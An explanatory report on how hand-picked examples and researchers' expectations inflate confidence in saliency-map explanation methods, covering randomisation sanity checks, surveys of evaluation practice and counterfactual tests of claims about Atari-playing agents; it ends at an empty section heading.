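# Hand-picked test images in interpretability research and the bias of the researcher's expectations

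## How the choice of images can make an explanation method look better than it is

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cat" or "soup bowl". Today's classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes the rule they use to tell a cat from a dog. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the labels are mostly right, and a person who reads those numbers afterwards learns almost nothing. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network responds to. Much of its evidence consists of pictures, which researchers often choose themselves, and their choice can make a mediocre technique look excellent.

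Explanation methods identify which parts of an input, or which internal units of a network, account for the network's output. A unit is a single neuron or a feature map, which is a grid of neurons that all respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For photographs, these methods usually produce a saliency map, also called an attribution map or heat map, which is an image-sized map that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives an example in which a network labels a photograph as a cat, the map highlights the cat's ears, and the reader concludes that ears matter most when the network identifies a cat. That conclusion may be right, but it is about the network in general and rests on a single photograph.

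Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change parts of the photograph, for instance by covering a patch, and record how much the score for "cat" changes. Gradient methods run the unaltered photograph through the network and calculate, for every pixel, how much the score for the class of interest would change if the pixel's value rose by a tiny amount. The larger the change, the brighter the pixel on the map. Two variants are very common. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, computes a map for each and averages them, because raw gradients fluctuate wildly at small scales. Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only as far as the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage with small feature maps. It weights each feature map by its influence on the class score, adds them up, keeps the positive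 part and stretches the result over the photograph, so its maps show blurry patches rather than fine outlines.

The most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, or how far it reflects what the model in fact used. It is also the hardest to observe, because nobody has a list of the true reasons to check explanations against, as they do with a classifier's labels. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, trace the habit of printing a few reasonable-looking examples to this lack of an agreed test. *Saliency Maps* parodies the resulting standard of proof as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already". Limited space also contributes to the habit, because a method run on 10,000 test photographs yields 10,000 maps and a conference paper has room for only a handful.

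A hand-picked image is a test image that a person chose by judgement rather than by a selection rule, which is a written procedure fixed before anyone has seen an explanation. Hand-picked images can legitimately show readers what a method's output looks like, and one well-chosen failure is enough to refute the claim that a method always works. But no number of hand-picked successes can establish that a method *usually* works, even though most readers will conclude this from a page of convincing maps.

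### Where expectation gets in

Expectation bias, which psychologists usually call confirmation bias, is the tendency of researchers to select, notice and accept results that match what they expected. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) uses the American Psychological Association's definition, a tendency to gather supporting evidence and to dismiss or not look for contrary evidence. For explanations of models, the paper uses the term more narrowly to mean believing an explanation just because it fits what one already thought. In work with images, the bias can affect even an honest researcher when they choose which images to show, read an unclear map, or decide to stop looking for examples.

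A researcher who builds a new method looks at dozens of maps while getting it to work, remembers the clean ones, and uses them as figures in the paper. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection leads to cherry picking "intentionally or unintentionally". It can happen unintentionally because there is nearly always a decent reason to drop a muddled map, such as a dark photograph, a second animal in the picture, or a network that was unsure of the label. But the researcher finds the reason after seeing the map, and does not check for the same problems when a map comes out well.

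Choosing images whose maps look sensible can also hide problems with the classifier. As Nauta and colleagues point out in their discussion of plausibility and correctness, an odd map may mean that the method failed, or that it correctly showed the network relying on something odd. The map alone is not enough to tell which happened. Suppose a classifier relies on the animal in 70% of photographs and on the background in the other 30%. A perfectly faithful method would produce strange maps for 30% of the photographs, while a crude procedure that outlined the largest object would produce hardly any. A researcher who judges by looks will prefer the crude procedure. A researcher who uses the faithful method but prints only its sensible maps will leave out the cases that could have shown readers the classifier's problem.

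People can interpret a map in different ways even when nobody has filtered the maps. *Saliency Maps* runs three methods on a photograph of a dog guarding a book, which VGG-16, an older and much-studied network, labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. For a bowl of ramen correctly labeled "soup bowl", the SmoothGrad map fits an explanation based on the eggs and chopsticks, and the Grad-CAM map fits one based on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. Molnar concludes, "We just do not know", but a reader who already expected either explanation would find a map that fits it. Leavitt and Morcos compare this kind of inspection to a Rorschach test, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) also describes how expectations influence the way people read saliency patterns.

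Cinà and colleagues imagine a case with higher stakes, in which a clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. Several maps highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician knows fatty liver as a metabolic condition, recognises it in the highlighted area, and assumes that the model has learned to recognise it too. Nothing on the map justifies that assumption. Unlike the variable "age" in a table of patient data, a single pixel doesn't refer to anything, so the person looking at the map supplies all the meaning of a bright region.

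*HIVE* (2021), an evaluation of four visual explanation methods with human participants, gives some idea of how strong this effect is in practice. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. With one of the methods, they found 72.4% of the correct predictions on bird photographs convincing, but in every study participants tended to believe the model whether or not it was right. These participants were judging someone else's model, so the results don't directly show how researchers judge their own methods. Cinà and colleagues describe empirical work on confirmation bias in explainable AI as scarce, and almost none of the work they list concerns authors. The case for expectation bias among researchers therefore rests more on general psychology and individual episodes in the literature than on direct measurement.

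Researchers can take some of the freedom out of interpreting a map by stating their interpretation as a condition before looking. Cinà and colleagues use hypotheses of the form "if A, then B". For a model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous, A might be that the photograph contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the map's total score falls inside the rectangle around the crossing. The validity of the hypothesis is the proportion of photographs satisfying A whose maps also satisfy B, so one striking map counts as only one case among all those that qualify. The threshold is a weakness, because two sets of maps can have equal validity even if the scores in one vary far more. Cinà and colleagues therefore also measure how far the individual explanations lie from one that fits the hypothesis.

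Researchers can also bias the evidence by choosing when to stop looking at images. Leavitt and Morcos borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many small decisions that are not fixed in advance, and whether to collect more data is the first on the list they quote. A researcher who has seen three maps that highlight cats' ears tends to stop and report a finding, but keeps looking if one of the three highlights the sofa instead. The search therefore tends to end when the evidence happens to look good. An idea that fits only half of all images will fit the first three inspected one time in eight, and an idea that fits one image in five will yield three supporting examples after 15 images on average (both figures are this report's own calculations).

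*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of studies with saliency maps, warns that once AI experts have found an apparent fault in a few examples, the maps can keep them from looking for others. The warning is based on a small observation. In an exercise with a deliberately flawed bird classifier, one participant decided from a few images that the model relied too heavily on colour and looked at other species to confirm it, but didn't work out which colours caused the problem or look for other faults. Other participants formed a wrong idea from very few images and never checked it. The review still considers saliency maps a valuable aid for detecting bias in models.

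### The arithmetic of picking the best images

Hand-picking images has a larger effect than most people would guess. The calculations below are the author's own, use invented cases, and assume that a method's success on one image is independent of its success on another.

Suppose a method produces a good map on 60% of images. A researcher tries it on 20 photographs and prints six good maps. The number of good maps among the 20 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12, so the probability of getting at least six is 99.8%. If the researcher had instead drawn six photographs at random and printed every result, the probability of six good maps would have been 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

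| Share of images with a good map | Chance of at least six good maps among 20 candidates | Chance that six images drawn at random are all good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 87% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.07% |

When a researcher picks six maps for a figure from 20 candidates, a method that fails on seven images out of ten will supply six good ones more often than not. With 50 candidates, it would do so 99.9% of the time. Readers can no longer use such a figure to tell methods apart. If one method works on 80% of images and another on 40%, six good maps from a random draw of six are 64 times as likely under the better method, which is strong evidence. Six good maps picked from 20 are only about 1.14 times as likely, which is almost no evidence, though the two figures may look identical.

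Many papers compare a new method with older ones in a figure where each row shows the same photograph under every method. This is fairer if a rule determines which photographs appear, but it looks fairer even when the author picks them by hand. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each gives the better map on half of the photographs. An author with 20 candidate photographs has a 98% chance of finding at least six on which the new method does better.

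Picking the best images also favours erratic methods over consistent ones. Suppose each map gets a score between 0 and 1, perhaps the share of the map that falls on the animal. (Such a score means little without knowing what a random map would get on the same photograph.) Method A has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Method B is better and more consistent, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Method A's best image then scores about 0.73 and method B's about 0.59, so anyone who compares only the best images will choose the worse method. Even the better of two images lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which puts method A slightly ahead, at 0.535 against 0.528. The worst of 20 would give the opposite impression, at roughly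 0.17 for method A and 0.41 for method B, but papers seldom show their worst cases.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that authors who show individual examples also show where those examples fall in the distribution of the quantity being measured. For method A, that would mean printing the 0.73 map with a note that the average is 0.45. The note takes only one line, but it requires scoring every image, which is much more work than choosing six pictures. How many images are enough depends on how small a difference the author wants to detect.

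### How many papers rely on examples alone

The best count of the practice is in the systematic review by Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and off-topic work left 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. About 100 of these (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples without a systematic test. Another 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people; some did both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field of application.

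The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period. The review also cites two older counts that showed much lower rates of evaluation. Adadi and Berrada (2018) found that only 5% of the papers they analysed evaluated and quantified their method, and Nunes and Jannach found evaluation beyond toy examples in 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conferences may explain some of the difference.

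The 33% is not an exact count of papers that relied on hand-picked images, mainly because the review did not record how authors chose their examples. Some of the anecdotal papers may have drawn theirs at random, and many of the 58% surely printed chosen images next to their numbers. The figure also covers methods for text, tables and graphs as well as photographs. The reviewers read the main text of each paper but not the appendices, where authors often put additional results, and their title search missed papers that speak only of "saliency" or "attribution". Some authors without a quantitative test argued that their model was interpretable by design, or offered mathematical theory instead. Quantitative tests can also depend on expectations. In 73 papers the quantitative evaluation covered exactly one property, often what the reviewers call Coherence, which is agreement with prior knowledge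 and beliefs. Such a test measures how well explanations match what people expected. The review includes no papers from after 2020.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted how many papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 also contained a phrase that suggested human testing, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Sixteen of those were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

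That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search caught only papers that used certain pairs of words in the title or abstract, and the published list of search terms omits "user study", a common name for this kind of test. The search also excluded workshop papers, reviews and work in languages other than English. The total includes some papers that need no human test, such as those in which scientists use an explanation to find a mechanism that specialists can check directly, although Suh and colleagues expect these to be a small minority. They add that even a tenfold error in the search would raise the rate only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers rather than relying on abstracts, found user studies in 22%, a rate about thirty times as high. Their sample came from a dozen selective conferences, so the two numbers need not agree, but 22% is the safer figure for leading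 venues.

The studies with people varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and Suh and colleagues found many evaluations that amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the result was explainable. Testing on people also doesn't by itself remove the bias from hand-picked images. If researchers choose photographs that make the method look good, adding participants won't correct the bias, because they all judge the same photographs.

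## Saliency maps that looked right on randomised networks

A researcher can test a saliency method on the same photographs by randomising the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this test on the then-popular gradient methods, and several still produced sensible-looking maps for networks that could no longer classify anything.

Until then, the evidence for these methods had been mostly visual. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that even the inventors of SmoothGrad judged their maps by eye. The plain gradient produces maps that look rather like static. Newer methods produced cleaner maps, and researchers took these to be better.

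The 2018 study started from the requirement that a map explaining a trained network's output should look different once the network's weights are randomised. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the network has learned.

### Two ways to break a network

In the weight test, the researchers computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights of the network's top layer (the one that produces the class scores) with random numbers, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a map depended on.

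For the label test, the researchers trained a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled, so that a handwritten 3 might count as a 7. A network can get more than 95% of such training images right only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers compared this network's saliency maps with those of an identical network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps are the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, they do not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

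Besides Inception v3, they used two small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). They ran the label test only on the small networks, so they never tried it on ordinary photographs.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by importance and gives 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Since a pixel can count for or against a class, they calculated it once with plus and minus signs and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To establish what counts as a low score, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures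 were almost exactly zero.

The paper doesn't give the number of images behind its similarity curves. An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), used 200 per dataset. The digits were drawn at random, but the authors chose the 200 photographs to span ten very different classes, from banjo to scuba diving. Picking classes by hand does less harm here than in a display of attractive maps, because each photograph serves as its own control, but a later objection showed that it still does some harm.

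### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should, but in the weight test the guided backpropagation maps stayed practically the same on every network and dataset, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each unit on the way back to the image, which gives crisp maps with clear outlines. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues use an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. They print the map from a trained network next to one from a network with entirely random weights, and the two are virtually indistinguishable.

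Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed. That result is a little less certain. In the published peer reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer suspected an error because the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. The suspicion makes sense, because multiplying a guided backpropagation map that stays the same by a Grad-CAM map that changes should give a map that changes.

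Results were mixed for two further methods. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values of the photograph. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image (usually black) to the photograph and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. With both methods, a viewer could still make out the shape of a junco, a small songbird, after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when calculated ignoring the signs of the values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

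Multiplying the gradient by the image explains most of this, because it copies the image's structure into the map. When the researchers replaced the gradient with random numbers, the product still showed that structure, especially for digits on a black background.

Grad-CAM showed the opposite mismatch. The researchers count it among the methods that passed, but its SSIM curve was at the top of the chart, close to those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because blurry maps are similar patch by patch, whatever they highlight.

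In the label test, which used a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, which looks reasonable. The researchers concede that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps from such a network for legitimate ones.

### Why an outline convinces

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no network or training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

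Someone who sees a photograph of a junco with the label "junco" already expects the bird to matter. The bird has more edges than the blurred background, so an edge detector outlines its beak, wing and tail, and the viewer takes these to be the network's reasons. The outline would have been the same whatever the network had answered. The researchers say that the viewer is "at risk of confirmation bias" here. This is perhaps the clearest case of it in the field, because the map contains no information about the network and still seems to confirm what the viewer thought.

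"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" offers a partial explanation of why gradient methods draw edges. Its example is a network with a single layer, which slides a 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it gave a positive result. In a uniform patch of sky this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with random filters too. The researchers say only that "perhaps" something similar holds for deep networks. One of the NIPS reviewers was unconvinced that it counts against the methods, since a one-layer network of this kind is more or less an edge detector and a correct explanation of it should show edges.

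Better image selection would not have exposed the failure. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 photographs at random and reports honestly that 95% of the guided backpropagation maps neatly outline the object. The photographs are not cherry-picked, but the result doesn't show what the network learned, because a randomised copy might also reach 95%. A localisation score has the same problem. The researcher also needs maps from a randomised network, and with that comparison even a single photograph can be strong evidence. The pair of X-ray maps is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always reflects what the network learned in training.

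### Whether the test was fair

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection within months, in reply to the workshop version. They defended integrated gradients on MNIST digits. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline the method gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most pixels. Even two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions. On 50 randomly drawn digits, the correlation between maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero when the scores kept their signs. Without signs, and counting only the pixels that weren't black, it levelled off around 0.4, about what one gets by multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers.

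The full paper addressed this point by reporting both versions of the correlation, which is why integrated gradients neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. But Sundararajan and Taly themselves note that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. They recommend showing positive and negative pixels separately, which would help, though they leave open how viewers would interpret the result.

A deeper objection concerns the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network responds to the digit, and so may a random one, because there is nothing else to respond to. A perfect explanation method could then give similar maps for both and fail the test. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may cause the same problem. In the language of causal inference,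 the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researcher tests it on. They propose to measure the effect of training on the map of an image x as

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where S is the map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, and M′ a random network. In words, the researcher takes the difference between the trained and the random network's maps for every task the image could belong to, and averages these differences by how probable each task is. The 2018 test used only the ordinary task.

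So they designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the espresso's group of classes. The random network's maps lit up both pictures. After training, the maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation lit up only the espresso, so both methods passed.

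This shows that guided backpropagation *can* respond to what a network has learned. But someone with ordinary single-object photographs still can't tell from the map whether the network works. The evidence is also only example maps, without similarity scores to show how typical they are, and the espresso network was right only about 77% of the time. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a method must depend on the model, but they worry that a fairer test may be so easy to pass that it no longer separates good methods from bad.

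Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting rankings of saliency methods. In one, they blurred the 30 patches that a map scored highest, one after another, and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient on this test, and so did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. The order was reversed on the test that randomises the network's weights. They chose their images by a crude rule, taking the first 1,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and averaged the results.

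Part of the reason is that the weight test rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which leaves almost nothing in the numerator. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random dots each time would get a nearly perfect mark. Gradients in deep networks behave a good deal like noise, so some of the plain gradient's success in 2018 may have come from its static.

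Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that a weak set of inputs to a unit contributes at least as much as a strong set. When the two sets are equally large, the strong set is at least ten times as strong, and its total contribution is positive, that probability is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a layer. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, left its class scores largely unchanged, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

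These arguments work best against partial randomisation. In the X-ray example, no learned layers were left, yet guided backpropagation still produced the same picture. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should change an explanation. They would use the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Almost everyone in this dispute had a method of their own at stake. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, Binder and several of his co-authors had invented LRP, and Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2018 study, had worked on SmoothGrad, which did well in the label test. This doesn't make the proofs or measurements wrong, but each group found the fault that its expectations gave it a reason to look for, and it took the work of all of them to find out what the test measures.

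### The test since 2025

The weight test has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of faithfulness, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) includes it in an assessment framework. A reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for the result of at least one of the two tests. Some authors still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, though noise would also have given low similarity.

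Other researchers now interpret the randomisation test more carefully. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a method called SplitLRP barely changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. By the standard of 2018, that would have justified discarding the method, but the paper cites the test's known shortcomings and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

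Different similarity measures can still give opposite results. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between maps before and after randomisation was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A researcher who reported only the overlap could have called this a clear pass, and one who reported only the cosine similarity could have called it a failure. The overlap is the better guide here because cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

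No other test has settled the matter. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations rest on hidden assumptions and don't allow a fair comparison of saliency maps. They also find that the maps give too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationship between its classes or the effect of changes to the image. Binder and colleagues relied on tests that blur or cover patches of the image. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, the results of such tests depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

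Recent studies choose their test cases more carefully. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran the weight test on 32 randomly drawn photographs for each random seed. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of a weather model, ran its checks on Hurricane Laura, the example in its main text, as well as on 50 randomly drawn targets and the 50 on which the model made its largest errors. Readers can then see whether the hurricane was typical and whether the explanations also pass the checks where the model does worst.

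## Stories read into the saliency maps of game-playing agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, such as which joystick moves earn points in an Atari game. A saliency map of one frame marks the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's next move or its estimate of the points still to come.

It is easier to read stories into the saliency maps of agents than into those of image classifiers. A classifier gives one label to one photograph, but an agent makes thousands of moves in a row, so a researcher who sees a bright patch on the map can connect it with whatever the agent did just before or after. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen counted how often researchers had tested such connections, and then tested three of their own.

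### 46 claims and three tests

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about how an agent behaves, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 claims described the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 were supported by an experiment or other direct evidence.

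The claims are not fully independent, since 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues and eight more from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017). Two of the 11 papers (18%) tested at least one claim, which is higher than the 7% of claims that were tested but still low.

Testing an interpretation of a saliency map can take little work. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right next to the route. The agent did not eat it. In all three tested cases the evidence agreed with the researchers' interpretation, though researchers have little reason to publish an explanation they have just refuted.

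The untested claims have three faults, according to the survey. The first is subjectivity. When the highlighting on a racing agent's saliency map moved from the other cars to the counter showing how many were left to overtake, Yang and colleagues wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance", but nothing in a saliency map defines celebrating. The second is that no observation could count against some of the claims. The third is cognitive bias. People learn video games by sorting the screen into objects and working out what causes what, and they assume that the agent has done the same.

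The survey's example of an unfalsifiable claim comes from *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016). In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. The paper shows three saliency maps of frames containing a diver. In one, the diver is bright, and the caption calls it "misunderstood as an enemy". In another, the diver and an enemy are both bright, so the network noticed both. In the last, the diver is dark, and therefore unnoticed. A bright diver and a dark one both fit the idea that the agent doesn't understand divers, so the maps could hardly have contradicted it.

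Zahavy and colleagues had better evidence for a broader claim. They recorded 120,000 game states and found that the agent's estimate of future points didn't rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent also never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. It had probably not learned what divers are worth, but it may not have taken them for enemies, since an agent that fires all the time will also fire at divers. A researcher could test whether it did by putting a diver in front of the submarine, with no enemies nearby, and comparing how often the agent fires with and without the diver.

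### Changing the game so that the story can fail

Atrey and colleagues first restate an interpretation of a saliency map in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They then change the game in a way that should not alter the map or the behaviour if the claim is true.

Counterfactual tests of these stories change the state of the game, not just the pixels. Saliency methods blur or paint over a patch of the screen, which produces images the game could never display, and a network's response to such images may mean little. ToyBox, a re-implementation of several Atari games, lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the frame by the game's own rules. The change also has to be narrow. Mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout preserves any hole in the wall, but moving the player across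 a board with enemies changes its distance from all of them at once, so a researcher couldn't tell which change mattered.

The most detailed example from Atrey and colleagues is Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Throughout the game, the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's figure. They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score is associated with reward. Or, because Amidar runs the same way every time, the agent might use each score value to look up its next move. They turned this into the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide for crossing the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

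The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways and compared 1,000 time steps of play with the original game, averaging over 50 samples. The correlations below are between the change in reward and the change in the score's brightness in saliency maps made by masking whole objects.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
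| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |
| Frozen at one value | 0.041 |

The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score in the saliency maps changed over time almost as it had in the original game. Even at the largest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. A researcher watching only the maps would have seen little sign that anything was wrong.

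The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the table in its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values were calculated as if 1,000 successive moments of play were independent, which they are not. Atrey and colleagues also set the brightness to zero once an agent had died and held its reward at the last value, which could produce some correlation by itself. The correlations are small either way, so the map is still a poor guide to behaviour.

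But the map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since changing the score made a difference. The brightness could not show how the agent used the score, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the score worked like a page number.

A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright in the saliency map of the original frame, but when Atrey and colleagues shifted or mirrored the wall, the brightness didn't move with the tunnel. They measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball. The result is evidence against the agent recognising tunnels wherever they appear, but an agent could still have learned to aim at one side. Zahavy and colleagues' Breakout agent, for example, dug its tunnel on the left.

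The remaining case began with an impression that enemies in Amidar looked brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed this at all clearly for only one of five enemies, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. (The table lists −0.298 for another, but the p-value beside it fits −0.030.) In maps made by blurring patches, all five correlations lay between −0.19 and −0.32, so the impression had some basis. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. In the blur-based maps, only one enemy still showed a correlation, and it was weak (−0.126).

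Atrey and colleagues picked these three claims by watching episodes and noting "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors". They didn't rerun the agents from the 11 surveyed papers. Their experiments show that a convincing reading can be wrong, but don't provide an estimate of how many of the 46 claims are false.

### Choosing a frame and interpreting it

A researcher can go wrong by choosing frames that happen to suit a story or by reading an expected meaning into an ambiguous one. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* is open to both errors. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted the strategies and features that "stood out", so the frames printed in the paper are hand-picked.

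In one Pong frame, the ball is flying towards the agent, but the saliency map highlights the agent's own paddle and not the ball. The researchers explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent hardly needs to watch it. In another frame, the agent has just hit a winning shot, and the map highlights only the ball. The researchers explain that neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. Each explanation is plausible alone, but the ball is just as predictable after the shot as before it, so by the first explanation it should not be highlighted in the second frame either.

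Drawing frames at random would fix the selection problem by showing readers how often the ball is dark, but it would not tell them what a dark ball means. In Amidar, the score was bright for most of the game, so almost any random sample would have included it without favoring either explanation. More elaborate selection rules have the same limitation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared videos of moments drawn uniformly from an agent's play with videos of moments picked by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS. Both rules take the choice of moments away from the researcher, but viewers still have to interpret what they see.

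Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They discuss Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball, because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down. The agents' saliency maps don't reveal this reliance, since they highlight the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect for a competent player. Researchers discovered it by hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour, which made the agents play worse. Checking a thousand random frames with the same three objects highlighted would only have strengthened the impression that the agents play as expected.

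Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to many games. They made changes that should leave a game no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Human players' scores rose in 13 of 15 games after such a change, while even the most robust standard agent lost more than half of its performance in 10. A drop like this shows that the agent depended on something that changed, but a narrower test is needed to identify it.

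### Maps as a source of hypotheses

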